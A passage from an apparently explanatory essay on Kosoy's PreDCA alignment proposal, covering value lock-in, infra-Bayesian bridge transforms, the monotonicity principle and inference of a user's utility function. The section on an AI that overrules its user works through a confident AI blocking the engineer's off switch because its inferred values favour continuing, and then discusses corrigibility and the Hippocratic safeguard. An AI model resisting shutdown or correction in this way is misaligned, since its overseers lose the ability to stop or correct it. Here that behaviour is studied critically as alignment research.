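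Value lock-in is a term from the philosopher William MacAskill. The economist Robin Hanson describes it in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* as the point when the values that control actions stop changing. Hanson says MacAskill mixes up two ways this could happen. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world, or competition might gradually favour the fittest values. The worry about PreDCA is of the first kind.

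Soto assumed that the user would want to leave many decisions to future people and that the AI would respect this, so he didn't expect it to enforce the user's present opinions forever. But he thought that PreDCA would still have subtler lasting effects, because it points the AI at messy patterns of human behaviour rather than a small set of well-understood values. Biases might be so numerous and systematic that even a very capable method couldn't separate what people broadly agree on from the peculiarities of one civilization, some of which could have awful consequences.

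Kosoy answered that she didn't consider lock-in a meaningful concern. If the user cares about later moral development, that is already one of the user's values, and an AI that serves the user will allow for it. Suppose the engineer has never thought much about animals but wants people to keep debating how to treat them. An AI that ended the debate by enforcing her current habits would fail her. The engineer's program also includes how she would respond to arguments she hasn't heard yet, so the AI has some information about how her views might change.

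This leaves changes that the user wouldn't endorse even after thinking about them. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, an essay about how AI developers should use their power, asks readers to imagine that the ancient Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago. It argues that the future should be great on its own terms, without locking in humanity's current moral opinions, and that a small group shouldn't directly decide how it goes. One commenter objected that humans wouldn't all converge on a single set of values, however long they reflected.

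A Roman might have valued moral debate but still rejected the abolition of slavery, however long the debate went on. An AI that served him perfectly might have prevented abolition. We would call that a disaster, but he would say the AI had done what he wanted. Kosoy's test of alignment uses the user's own utility function and beliefs, so by design it would count this AI as aligned. Soto understood her to care only about maximizing her current preferences, which might include the long-term flourishing of humanity. He expected most people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, to disagree. Kosoy accepted the description and said she thought most of them were confused about ethics.

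Her reply is consistent, but it answers only part of Soto's concern. If the AI infers the user's values correctly, the user may have nothing to regret in the result. If it mistakes one of the user's biases for a value, the user has a reason to object by their own standards, and the AI may already have acted irreversibly on that bias. If there is only one user, other people have reasons to object even when the inference is perfect.

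Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, argued in the 2022 discussion for postponing the problem. He thought humanity would need decades of experience with advanced AI before handing the long-term future to a system that acts on human values as a whole, and that locking in the wrong future by rushing would be catastrophic. He preferred to start with an AI that performs one limited task, sufficient to stop anyone from destroying the world. The standard example of a limited task is putting two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level on a plate.

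Kosoy doubted that the limited task was easier. She argued that "the utility function of a given agent" is a natural concept that should have a fairly short mathematical definition, whereas "put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" is not, because the meaning of "undesirable" is very complex. If she is right, designers may not be able to postpone the question of values, since even the limited AI would need to know much of what people value. Bensinger thought designers might avoid this problem by restricting what the AI thinks about, for instance to one small volume of space, though he didn't know how to build such an AI.

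### An AI that overrules its user

The cut-off also affects how the AI responds when the living user tries to stop it. Kosoy admitted in 2022 that a confident AI would defer to the user only as far as the values it had inferred required.

Suppose the engineer reaches for the off switch. The AI calculates that, by her earlier values, letting it continue is worth 90 and switching it off is worth 50. She would dislike being overruled, which subtracts 10. Overruling her is therefore worth 80, so the AI blocks the switch. If the 90 rests on a mistake about her values, she was right to try to stop the AI. An AI unsure of her values could treat her attempt as evidence that something was wrong, but one confident that it has identified her program may have already predicted the attempt and taken it into account.

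John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, pointed out in the same discussion that people care about being able to correct their AI, so an AI that served human values should accept some correction. In the example, if the engineer minded being overruled enough for it to count as a loss of 50, the AI would let her press the switch. But this protection depends on the same inferred values that may be wrong, and Wentworth himself wouldn't rely on it without theory and evidence about how large an error it could correct.

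*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, which Steven Byrnes wrote before Kosoy proposed PreDCA, describes a similar argument in her earlier work. If the designers set the objective up properly, an AI that seizes its own off switch will score badly, so a proof that the AI scores well would show indirectly that it doesn't seize the switch. Byrnes was sceptical, because he expected researchers would have to rule out this kind of behaviour directly before they could prove anything about a powerful AI's score. The argument also has a more basic difficulty in PreDCA, where seizing the switch scores badly only if the inferred values count against it.

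Kosoy is doubtful about corrigibility, the property of an AI that doesn't resist correction by its designers, and considers the concept unnatural and underspecified. Any safeguard has to assume that some part of the design works, and she asks why we should assume that designers who may have ruined the AI's values by mistake haven't also ruined its willingness to accept correction.

### The Hippocratic principle

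As a safeguard, Kosoy suggested combining PreDCA with a condition she had proposed earlier, the Hippocratic principle. It requires that the AI not make things worse than they would be if the user handled them alone, in expectation and by the user's own beliefs. Slightly simplified, her formal version is

E_ζ[ ( E[V | user acts] − E[V | AI acts] )₊ ] ≤ ε.

Here V is how good the outcome is from the user's point of view, ζ is the AI's prior over possible universes, and ε is a small number. The subscript + means that a negative difference counts as zero. The condition must hold no matter which event determines when V is measured.

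Because of that subscript, large gains in some universes can't make up for losses in others. Suppose the user would reach a value of 50 without the AI. With the AI in charge, the value is 90 in 99% of universes and 0 in the remaining 1%. The average rises from 50 to 89.1, but the expected loss is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. If ε is 0.1, the loss is too large and the AI is not allowed to go ahead.

Kosoy outlined a way to satisfy the condition in a simpler setting, where the AI and the user share one set of controls and the AI decides who uses them. The user regularly reports how likely she is to succeed at a task and how soon she might succeed or fail. The AI makes short interventions, choosing among actions she might plausibly have taken herself and favouring those after which she reports better prospects.

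An intervention might improve the report by deceiving the user. If her own behaviour would corrupt the report with probability 0.1%, and the AI picks from the most promising 10% of what she might do, the probability of corruption is at most 0.1% / 10% = 1%. Kosoy acknowledged that these limits reduce the AI's performance. In chess, such an AI would play much better than its user but worse than an AI that simply tried to win.

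The principle also provides a weak form of deference. If the engineer tries to modify the AI, the AI may resist only if it can conclude with high confidence that resisting is harmless. Kosoy argues that it can't reach this conclusion when the modification is beneficial, provided its information about the engineer's policy and preferences is reliable.

In PreDCA, that information comes from the AI's own identification of the user and her values. If the definitions select Mu, the principle protects Mu from harm. If they select the engineer but misread her values, V is wrong as well, and the AI may be highly confident that blocking the switch is harmless. These limits are inferences from how the principle works, and Kosoy doesn't discuss them. She offered the principle as protection against catastrophic mistakes made out of ignorance, and it could help while the AI is still unsure what the engineer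 wants. It helps much less once the AI is confident and wrong, which is when the lack of deference matters most.

Kosoy's other suggestion was to develop interpretability tools, which let people examine what an AI has learned. Before letting the AI act, its designers could use good enough tools to check which person it had identified and what values it had inferred. She said only that PreDCA needed more thought on this point.

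## Whether the framework picks out the right computations and can express human values

Most of the objections so far assume that the bridge transform correctly lists the programs the universe is running, and that a utility function over such programs can capture what a person wants. If the list is wrong, the AI may identify a user who doesn't exist or miss the real one. If the utility function can't express some of the user's values, the AI will pursue a distorted version of them even if it identifies the user perfectly. Soto raised both problems in his 2022 critique.

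### Two programs with opposite answers

Soto's example concerns a formal system T, meaning a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. Program P looks for a model of T, a mathematical structure in which all the axioms hold. Finding one would prove that T is consistent. Program Q tries to derive a contradiction from T, which would prove that T is inconsistent. Suppose both programs give up after a fixed time, and we know that one of them will succeed before then. P then outputs "yes" exactly when Q outputs "no".

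Now suppose a computer runs P and displays the answer, while no machine anywhere runs Q. An AI that knows the two outputs are opposite has only two cases to consider:

| Output of P | Output of Q | The screen |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | shows "yes" |
| no | yes | shows "no" |

The bridge transform counts P as running because the screen would look different if P's output were different. It counts Q as running for the same reason. Soto concluded that the theory detects which outputs the universe carries information about, not which programs it runs. He didn't think the AI could ignore the link between P and Q, because an AI that ignored such links wouldn't know basic mathematics. He also thought the quirk was too natural a part of the theory to fix with an ad hoc patch, and doubted that anyone would find the breakthrough needed to remove it.

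Kosoy didn't regard this as a fault. If Kosoy knows that a program Q is functionally equivalent to P, and P is an uploaded human (a person running as a computer program), then she considers Q an uploaded human too. PreDCA needs something like this because the engineer's program can be written in many ways, and the AI should recognize her even if it was looking for a different version. Kosoy's later revision of the theory keeps the requirement that logically equivalent programs run together or not at all.

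The answer depends on how much mathematics a hypothesis contains, a consequence neither of them discussed. If a hypothesis leaves out the link between P and Q, the table has four rows instead of two, and Q no longer counts as running. Two hypotheses with the same physics can therefore imply that different programs are running.

### The person in the room

In Soto's second, more disturbing case, P again searches for a model of T, but Q simulates a room with a person and a computer. The computer looks for a contradiction in T and gives the person an electric shock if and only if it finds one. Q outputs whether the person screamed, and we suppose she screams exactly when she gets a shock. P and Q still have opposite outputs, so by the earlier reasoning, a machine that runs only P also counts as running Q, which has a person in it.

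Soto expected Kosoy to answer that Q carries more information, because looking inside it could reveal much more than whether somebody screamed. He asked how to distinguish extracting information already in a program from rearranging the program so that it produces something new.

Kosoy replied that if the room exists, even in a simulation, many other computations are also running, namely everything the person outputs throughout the process. If there is only a computer running P, those other computations aren't running and no person exists. A rearranged version of Q that reported what the person muttered while waiting would count as running only if the physical world already contained that information.

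Soto accepted this at once. It answers his question with the counterfactual test that the transform already performs. For example, suppose the person makes 20 yes-or-no choices while she waits. If only P is running, the set α of computational universes that physics doesn't distinguish contains all 2²⁰ combinations of her choices, about a million, and they agree only on whether she screams. If the room exists, α contains one combination. (The numbers are invented.)

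PreDCA therefore needs far more than one matching output to recognize a user. A person is a large collection of computations, one for each situation she actually encounters, and the agent detector looks for the whole sequence. A pollster's model that correctly predicts the engineer's vote doesn't contain the engineer, because it matches only one of those computations.

Kosoy's answer covers the cases where one output is running and where all of them are. Kosoy and Appel also allow for partial realization, where the physical world narrows down a program's output without fully determining it, and for entanglement, where the world determines only how several outputs are related. A world might determine that the engineer refuses a bribe but not what she says when she does. The theory has no rule for how much of the bundle must be running for a person to be present, which is the same problem as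 with the coarse-grained user.

### Where the user ends

The detector also has to determine which inputs and outputs belong to the user. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy asks whether the boundary is at the user's retinas and muscles, the surface of the brain or the surface of the cortex. She also asks whether the user's inner monologue is part of the input and output or just part of the processing in between.

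The choice can change what the AI thinks she wants. Suppose the engineer has a tremor and spills her tea. If her outputs are muscle contractions, the spill is something she did, and the AI has to explain it as a goal or a mistake. If her outputs are the signals leaving her motor cortex, a tremor that starts further down is part of her surroundings, like a gust of wind. (This example is invented.)

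Kosoy answers that the designers don't have to draw the boundary, because each agent the detector finds is a program with its own inputs and outputs. She says she doesn't know how this would work out for humans, and would like to combine a more mature version of the theory with brain science.

She also studies metacognitive agents, which can run computations through an "internal interface" and observe the results, much as they act on the outside world and observe what happens. She speculates that a metacognitive version of the agency measure would treat some of a person's inner life, including inner speech, as input and output through this interface. Silently rehearsing an angry email would then count as an action, though it would affect only the engineer's later thoughts.

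The detector may find several answers that overlap. The program bounded by the engineer's muscles, the one bounded by her brain and the one bounded by her cortex are all running, and all three might score well as agents. A rule could keep only the highest-scoring program among those that overlap, but Kosoy doesn't give one. Without it, the AI might count three users in one chair and discard the true hypothesis. (This is an inference from the rule that there must be exactly one user.)

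### Values as facts about computations

Once the AI has found the user, it must express her values in terms that make sense under every hypothesis. A utility function written in terms of trees and people has no meaning under a hypothesis written in terms of quantum fields. Researchers call this an ontological crisis. One remedy is to attach to each hypothesis a map from its physics to a fixed vocabulary of things that matter. Kosoy and Appel reject this because such a map is another bridge rule and would bring back the problems of earlier bridge rules. For example, a hypothesis in which a constant of nature doubles whenever all paperclips are red would again have a short description.

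The utility function depends on the outputs of programs and on which programs the universe is running. For example, if an agent cares only about its own experiences, the relevant program is its own code. If an agent wants diamonds, the relevant programs are simulations of the physics used to define "diamond".

David Matolcsi, who studied infra-Bayesianism for about three months with Kosoy as his mentor, published a mostly critical review of it in February 2023. He thought it a good sign that a theory built to make sense of Occam's razor also offered a solution to the ontological crisis. But the solution requires accepting that all value depends only on which computations are running. Matolcsi called this view defensible but was uncomfortable with it, and he thought most people would like it even less. Building it into an AI powerful enough to take over the world would therefore go against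 his democratic intuitions.

He gave the example of an AI simulating each moment of someone's life on a different computer, with the moments run a thousand years apart and partly out of order. By the theory's standard, this would be as good as living the life normally. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* makes a similar point about place. Under the theory, whether a person runs in a human brain or on a supercomputer under Siberia matters only if it affects which other computations run. The theory can therefore express a parent's wish for her children to grow up as flesh and blood only through those effects.

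### How many copies

The set α shows whether the universe has settled a program's output. A world that runs a program once has the same α as one that runs it a thousand times, so the number of copies isn't defined.

There is an argument for counting exact duplicates of a computation only once. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, Matolcsi's follow-up to his review, considers a computer that simulates someone in pain and double-checks every step. In a sense it runs the simulation twice, but it seems odd to call this twice as bad. Making the computer's wires wider doesn't seem to add pain either. Two people suffering in different ways are still separate computations under the theory, so both count.

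Soto granted that Kosoy might be right about this, but he worried that the user would probably keep her ordinary intuitions about numbers, which would conflict with the AI's design. Suppose the engineer pays to prevent a second, identical run of a painful simulation. No utility function in the theory can represent that wish, so the AI has to explain her payment as a mistake or as a sign that she wanted something else.

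The theory can, however, distinguish versions of one program that have different experiences. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, by Gergely Szűcs, models an agent that makes quantum measurements and records the results. Szűcs found that the agent's program can be running on several incompatible histories at once, so the theory resembles the many-worlds interpretation, in which every result of a measurement occurs. But if a set of histories is very unlikely by the standard quantum probabilities, the highest probability that the agent isn't running on any of them is close to one.

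A person with several running histories needs a way to weigh them against each other. In the 2021 version of the theory, a general restriction on values meant that a selfish agent could care only about its best-off copy. If the engineer's program were running on one history full of joy and another full of agony, the agony would not count.

### The monotonicity principle

Kosoy and Appel's theory can only represent preferences on which running an additional program never makes an outcome worse. In symbols, let γ be the true computational universe and α the set that physics doesn't distinguish from it. A smaller α means that more is running. The principle requires a loss function L to satisfy

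L(γ, α₁) ≤ L(γ, α₂) whenever α₁ ⊆ α₂.

Kosoy illustrated this with an agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Under the principle, seeing neither must be the worst case and seeing both must be the best. She acknowledged that the principle has odd consequences. It implies that the destruction of the entire universe is always the worst possible outcome, and that creating a separate world can never do harm, whatever happens in it. It also implies that nothing is worse than death for a selfish agent.

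The restriction arises because the original bridge transform can never show that a program isn't running. Whenever it allows some α, it also allows every smaller α that contains γ. The AI plans for the worst case. If somebody gives it a loss function that penalizes a program for running, the worst case always includes that program, and the AI ends up acting on

L*(γ, α) = max of L(γ, α′) over all α′ ⊆ α that contain γ.

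When more computations are running, α is smaller and L* is a maximum over fewer sets, so L* cannot rise. L* therefore obeys the principle even if L doesn't.

Suppose the engineer thinks it would be terrible to run a detailed simulation of someone suffering, which she counts as a loss of 10. Somebody offers to give a child an ice cream if the AI runs the simulation. The ice cream reduces the loss by 1. (The bargain is Matolcsi's; the numbers are invented.)

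| The AI's choice | Loss by the engineer's values | Worst case under the original transform |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 10 |
| Accept | 9 | 9 |

If the AI refuses, it can't rule out that the simulation is running somewhere anyway, so it counts the full loss of 10. If it accepts, the simulation is certainly running but the child has an ice cream, so the AI accepts.

Szűcs found the same asymmetry with quantum measurements. The highest probability that the agent has observed any particular history is always one, because a more detailed description of the world could always include another copy of the agent that observed it. Szűcs therefore had to study the probability that a history is *not* observed.

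The principle would also distort what the AI learns about its user. Suppose the engineer once unplugged a computer because it was simulating a mind in pain. If the AI can only attribute monotone preferences to her, it can't conclude that she wanted the pain to stop. It might conclude that she wanted the computer for something better, and then have no reason not to run the same simulation on a spare machine. (This is an inference from the principle.)

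Kosoy reviewed the 2021 article about a year later and called the apparent conflict between this principle and human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution she knew required accepting some strange philosophical claim. She later described the conflict as by far the biggest issue with the framework, and therefore with PreDCA.

### Three ways to model the user

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy listed three ways PreDCA might proceed, depending on whether humans are physicalist or Cartesian agents:

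1. **The user and the AI are both physicalist.** The AI models the user as the same kind of agent as itself. In 2023 this meant either explaining why monotone preferences would suit humans after enough reflection, or rebuilding the theory without the principle. All the explanations Kosoy could imagine had conclusions that were hard to accept.
2. **The user is Cartesian and the AI is transcartesian.** This is Kosoy's fallback from the agreement conjecture, in which the AI treats the user's viewpoint as special. It would also avoid the principle.
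3. **The user is Cartesian and the AI is physicalist.** The AI translates the user's values into a utility function over computations. The translation loses any wish that a computation not run, so the AI isn't fully aligned with her.

One reader's explanation would support the first option. The reader suggested that evolution gave us very strong signals to avoid certain kinds of suffering, and that as a side effect people sometimes prefer not existing to existing. A mind that had fully thought through its preferences might not keep the preference for not existing. Even if this is right about despair, it doesn't obviously apply to a person's wish that strangers not suffer.

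Kosoy thought the loss in the third option might not matter much, because the AI would have no strong incentive to run computations the user dislikes. That is plausible for suffering that serves no purpose, but suffering can also be a by-product of something useful. An AI predicting how people will react to a policy has a reason to simulate them in detail, even if the simulated people would suffer.

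### Matolcsi's case against the theory

Matolcsi considered infra-Bayesian physicalism a failed framework because he thought the principle was built into it too deeply to remove without changing the whole theory. For the same reason, he didn't look closely at PreDCA, which would put an agent that follows this principle in charge of the universe. He wrote that he would rather have an AI that killed everyone to make paperclips than one unable to conceive of anything worse than non-existence.

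The best answer Matolcsi had heard from Kosoy was that if the universe we can reach is finite, space and energy used for a hell aren't available for a heaven, so even an AI with monotone values would rarely choose to build a hell. Matolcsi thought of several cases where it might. The AI could put everyone on Earth into labour camps to launch its space probes slightly sooner and fill more of the universe with happy computations later. Or it could run out of ordinary pleasures to create and build a torture chamber so that someone could have the joy of rescuing a victim from it. The designers could give the whole rescue scene a value of zero, but he didn't trust anyone to think of every such case in advance.

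Kosoy agreed that her arguments on such questions might be completely wrong. She wasn't proposing to build anything on them, and she thought working out the mathematics was usually a better way to understand the questions than arguing philosophically.

In the review, Matolcsi also questioned how simple the theory's hypotheses are. A physicalist hypothesis has no bridge rules, but it does include beliefs about the outputs of programs and how these relate to physics, so he didn't expect the true hypothesis to be short. Kosoy answered that any agent needs beliefs about computations it hasn't carried out, so physicalist agents are at no disadvantage compared with Cartesian ones. Matolcsi tentatively called the theory a promising attempt at the problem, though one with no proofs yet. He also found the formalism so complicated that he struggled greatly to calculate even the simplest toy example.

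In the follow-up, Matolcsi argued that the problem is more fundamental than physicalism. His only moral assumption is that the badness of torturing n identical copies of a person grows more slowly than n. An infra-Bayesian agent expects the worst wherever it has no information, so Matolcsi imagines it assuming that quarks contain enormous numbers of tiny copies of every possible torture. One more copy then adds almost no badness. If badness grows with the square root of n and a trillion copies already exist, the next one adds about 0.0000005, compared with 1 for the first. The same pessimism leads the agent to assume that there are no hidden ice creams, so a new one has its full value and the agent accepts the bargain.

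If badness grew in proportion to n, the next torture would be as bad as the first and the argument would fail. But that change would be hard to make in Kosoy and Appel's theory, because it doesn't count copies.

Kosoy replied that the conclusion follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. Her theory makes that assumption because it gives hypotheses good mathematical properties when the description of the physical world becomes more detailed. She conjectured that these properties are important for learning but didn't know whether they were necessary.

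Another commenter suggested changing the worst-case rule itself. Expecting the worst makes sense in most places because random interference usually does damage, but in a world carefully designed to cause suffering, random interference would probably help. The commenter therefore proposed assigning a utility of zero to the state that random interference tends towards, and having the agent assume that things drift towards zero instead of towards the worst case.

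### Hypotheses without the principle

Kosoy later found a way to drop the principle while keeping worst-case reasoning. Her spouse, Marcus Ogren, explained it with proofs in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* in April 2025 and credits her with all the mathematics.

The change starts with what counts as a hypothesis about running programs. In the original theory, such a hypothesis had to come out unchanged when one applied the bridge transform to it, which forced it to allow for every program running. The new version defines a "computationalist hypothesis" as a set Θ of contributions (probability distributions whose total may fall short of one) over pairs (γ, α), with two conditions:

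1. Every pair with positive weight has γ ∈ α. The true computational universe has to be one that physics allows.
2. Take any contribution in Θ and any function s that sends computational universes to computational universes. Replace each γ with s(γ), and delete the weight wherever s(γ) is not in α. The result must also be in Θ.

Suppose there are three computational universes, numbered 1 to 3. The first condition rules out the pair (3, {1, 2}), because universe 3 is the true one and physics excludes it. The second requires any hypothesis that allows (1, {1, 2, 3}) to allow (2, {1, 2, 3}) and (3, {1, 2, 3}) too, because nothing physical distinguishes the three universes. A hypothesis may still allow (1, {1}) by itself. So a hypothesis can't represent confidence in a program's output unless the universe is running that program.

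Ogren proves that, in this framework, if a hypothesis implies that one program runs exactly when a second program outputs 0, the second program must be running, at least in part. If the second program has only two possible outputs, it must be running fully.

To get such hypotheses from ordinary physical ones, Ogren uses the conservative bridge transform, which has four steps:

1. Apply the original, liberal transform.
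2. Keep only the maximal results, meaning those in which no α could be larger. This removes every claim that a program is running without a reason.
3. Apply every replacement s to what remains, as in the second condition.
4. Add all mixtures and limits of the results, along with every contribution that is nowhere larger than one of them.

In the ice cream case, suppose the simulation S outputs 0 or 1, and nothing physical depends on its output if the AI refuses. The liberal transform allows α to be {0}, {1} or {0, 1}, and S is running in the first two cases. The conservative transform keeps only {0, 1}, so S isn't running. This lowers the worst case for refusing from 10 to 0, so the AI refuses.

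Ogren proves that the conservative transform always produces a computationalist hypothesis once the physical details are dropped, and that applying it to a computationalist hypothesis returns the same hypothesis. Every computationalist hypothesis also results from applying the transform to some physical hypothesis, so the theory can now represent worlds in which particular programs aren't running. Intersections and weighted mixtures of computationalist hypotheses are computationalist hypotheses too. Ogren calls these properties weak evidence that the concept is natural. His proofs cover finite sets, and he expects them to extend smoothly to infinite ones.

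For PreDCA, the repair removes the main obstacle to the first of Kosoy's three options, and she has added a note there that explaining away the monotonicity principle no longer seems necessary. The repair should also let the third option preserve a user's wish that some computation not run. A selfish agent with several running histories no longer has to care only about the best of them. The repair also supports Ogren's argument that physicalist agents can avoid mindcrime, or harming minds by simulating them. An AI predicting how a person would react to something painful can make a rough estimate instead of running the person's program in full. Under the monotonicity principle, it would have had no reason to do so. Ogren adds that too much caution about mindcrime could keep an AI from learning, so it might need to ignore the risk on one trusted computer.

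### What the repair costs

With the liberal transform, making a hypothesis more specific never adds possibilities to the result. The conservative transform lacks this property, and Ogren gives a counterexample with a single physical state and a program with two possible outputs. If the hypothesis leaves the output open, the conservative transform implies that the program isn't running. Fixing the output makes the hypothesis more specific, but the transform then implies that the program is running, which the result for the broader hypothesis had ruled out. As Ogren notes, the conservative transform turns complete ignorance about how computation and physics are related into confidence that they are unrelated.

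This could matter a great deal for an AI that cares about suffering. The rest of this paragraph and the next are inferences from the counterexample. Suppose a short hypothesis describes a data centre only by its electricity use and temperature, and a longer one describes its chips. Under the short hypothesis, no simulated mind is running in the building, because nothing in the description depends on one, while under the longer hypothesis a million might be. The AI prefers short hypotheses, so it may be too confident that nobody is suffering in places it describes crudely. The original transform had the opposite fault, since its worst case always included suffering that the AI could do nothing about.

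Vague hypotheses also make it harder to identify the user. If a hypothesis doesn't describe the engineer's brain in enough detail for anything to depend on her program, her program counts as not running under the conservative transform, and the AI discards the hypothesis for having no user. The soft counterfactuals in the precursor test have a similar problem. Under the hypothesis that anything can happen, the conservative transform counts the AI's own code as not running whatever anyone does, so every agent would pass the test.

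Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle still reflects something true about learning, which is that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't become confident from evidence that one isn't. If she is right, an AI that acts as if no hidden suffering exists does so because of how the transform treats ignorance, and no amount of observation would confirm that there is none. This asymmetry also limits what anyone could prove about how well such an agent learns.

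Several of Szűcs's proofs about quantum mechanics use the monotonicity principle, so someone would have to check which results still hold without it. No one has shown that the conservative transform is the right replacement. Ogren suggests looking for a list of natural properties that only one transform satisfies, which might support the conservative transform or lead to a better one.

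## Inferring a utility function from the user's program

Finding the engineer's program gives the AI her whole policy but not her goals. Many utility functions fit any given policy, even without those that the monotonicity principle once excluded. Kosoy chooses among them with the same score that PreDCA uses to detect agents.

### Two versions of the score

*PreDCA*, a 2022 summary of a talk by Kosoy, sets out the original formula. For an agent G and a utility function U,

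g(G|U) = −log Pr_{π∼ξ}[ U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G*) ].

Here G* is the policy the agent actually follows, and ⌈G⌉ is the boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. U(⌈G⌉, π) is the utility if something inside that boundary followed π instead. g is the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn at random from a distribution ξ does at least as well as the agent's own. In base 2, g is about 10 bits if one random policy in a thousand does at least as well, and 20 bits if one in a million does.

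The AI then subtracts K(U), the description complexity of U. The difference, g(G|U) − K(U), measures how well U explains the agent. It also gives the relative probability of each utility function:

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr_{π∼ξ}[ U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G*) ].

The right-hand side equals 2^(g(G|U) − K(U)), so a utility function whose exponent is three bits higher than another's is eight times as probable.

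The 2023 measure, ADAM, looks for the shortest policy that does as well, instead of counting how many do. For a policy π,

g(π) = sup over U, M of ( min { K(π′) : E_{ζ_M, π′}[U] ≥ E_{ζ_M, π}[U] } − K(U, M) ).

M is in effect a programming language, and ζ_M is a prior that favours environments with short programs in that language, so M represents the agent's beliefs. For each pair of a utility function and a set of beliefs, we find the shortest policy π′ that does at least as well as π. We subtract the length of the pair, then take the highest result over all pairs (strictly, the supremum). If the beliefs are already known, a simpler version searches over utility functions only:

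g₀(π) = sup over U of ( min { K(π′) : E_{ζ, π′}[U] ≥ E_{ζ, π}[U] } − K(U) ).

The old and new measures can give different numbers. Suppose the shortest policy that serves a goal as well as the engineer's takes 300 bits, and about a million others (2²⁰) take 310 bits each. The new measure, which ADAM uses, gives 300. If ξ halves a policy's probability for each extra bit, the longer policies together have probability 2²⁰ × 2⁻³¹⁰ = 2⁻²⁹⁰, so the old measure gives about 290. Kosoy slightly prefers the new measure because she can show that, for any size, some policies of that size get a score close to their full length. She lists as an open problem whether the two measures always agree up to a constant.

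### The goal of doing exactly this

Any policy perfectly maximizes the goal of following that policy. By this standard even a table is a perfect agent, because it fully achieves the goal of being that table. If the AI accepted such goals, it would conclude that the engineer wanted to do exactly what she did, including her mistakes, and it could never improve on her actions.

Kosoy's answer is that this goal has to contain a full copy of the policy, so describing it takes as many bits as it explains. Suppose the engineer's policy takes 500 bits. (All the numbers here are invented, and a real person's policy would be far longer.)

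| Goal | Length of the goal | Shortest policy that serves it as well as hers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay healthy | 40 | 300 | 260 |
| Do exactly what she does | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Anything will do | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Be as unhealthy as possible | 42 | 5 | −37 |

No policy under 300 bits keeps her as healthy as her own does, so the 40-bit goal scores 260. The copied goal scores about zero. So does a goal that every policy satisfies, because a trivial policy is enough to achieve it. The reversed goal scores below zero because almost any simple policy would make her at least as unhealthy as her own does.

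Kosoy suggests reading a policy's score as the number of its bits that contribute to agency. If staying healthy is the best explanation available, 260 of the engineer's 500 bits contribute to agency. The rest might be habits, mistakes or accidents.

With the 2022 formula, this answer also depends on how ξ weighs policies. A commenter on the summary asked what would happen if ξ treated all sequences of actions as equally likely. If the engineer makes 10,000 yes-or-no choices, only one sequence in 2^10,000 matches hers, so the copied goal gets 10,000 bits for its fit and loses only 500 for its length. It would score higher than any more sensible goal whose fit was at least a tenth lower. The problem disappears if ξ favours short policies, as it does in the version Kosoy gave in 2023. The engineer's 500-bit policy then has a probability of around 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, which limits the copied goal's fit to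 about 500 bits.

In the summary, the AI also uses the score to choose among the programs that fit the user's known behaviour. It could therefore choose a program more single-minded than the engineer's real one, a risk the summary doesn't discuss. For example, a program that matches everything she has done so far, but would pursue health relentlessly from tomorrow, may score higher than hers. Choosing the shortest program, as Kosoy suggested in 2023, doesn't directly reward single-mindedness, but some very single-minded programs are also short.

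### Powerful optimizers with low scores

A computable policy's score can't be much higher than the policy's length, because the policies that do at least as well always include the policy itself. A short policy therefore gets a low score no matter how well it performs.

A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that this applies to some extremely capable agents. A program that searches possible plans and picks the best needs only a search procedure, a goal and a number that sets how long to search. A short formula can specify an astronomically large number, so the search can be almost exhaustive without making the program much longer. If the procedure takes 150 bits, the goal 40 and the number 20, the whole policy takes 210. Its score for that goal is at most 210 − 40 = 170, well below the engineer's 260. The commenter gave a heuristic argument that the policy wouldn't score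 high for other goals either.

Kosoy replied that she was well aware of the point and therefore expected this form of ADAM to be only a toy model. A more realistic measure would count computing time as well as length, so a program that takes longer than the age of the universe to run would not count as simple just because it is short.

That seems the right kind of repair, but until someone works it out, scores are a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is. The 2022 classifier relied partly on superintelligent attackers scoring much higher than humans, but one with a short program might not. (This consequence is an inference from the commenter's argument.)

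There is also a danger of mistaking noise for agency. Someone who flips a coin a thousand times and acts on the results has a policy that takes about a thousand extra bits to describe, but she is no more purposeful. Kosoy conjectures that the average score of a randomly generated policy is no higher, up to a constant, than the length of the program that generates it, so such randomness wouldn't help.

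### One policy, many utility functions

Even a perfect measure of agency might not determine what an agent wants. Kosoy first considers the ideal case of a policy with an infinite score that is exactly optimal for some computable utility function. She uses AIXI, a standard model of an ideal agent that maximizes expected utility under a prior favouring simple environments.

Some ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every utility and adding 5 changes no decision. Kosoy's uniqueness conjecture said that little else could vary. If the same policy π\* is AIXI for two computable utility functions u and v, then the functions should be *locally equivalent*. This means that around every possible history x there are numbers α > 0 and β such that

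u(y) = αv(y) + β

for all histories y close enough to x, where histories are close if they agree for a long time from the start. The numbers α and β may differ from one region to another.

A commenter first suggested that squaring a utility function would leave its maximum in the same place and so break the conjecture. Kosoy replied that squaring changes expected values. For example, an agent choosing between a guaranteed utility of 0.6 and an even chance of 1 or 0 compares 0.6 with 0.5 and takes the guaranteed option. After squaring, it compares 0.36 with 0.5 and takes the gamble.

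The commenter next suggested that in the game of Go, changing the value of some bizarre losing position from −1 to −1.01 shouldn't affect the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false" and gave a simple counterexample. Given any utility function with values between 0 and 1 and an action the optimal policy never takes, one can set the utility of everything that follows the action to 0. This makes the action less attractive, so the agent still avoids it.

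For instance, suppose the engineer never enters a casino. One utility function assigns 0.3 to her winning at roulette and 0.1 to her losing, while another assigns 0 to both. If both assign 0.8 to staying out, the same policy is optimal under each, but only the first ranks winning above losing.

Kosoy suggested four possible repairs:

- Let utility depend only on what the agent observes and not on its actions.
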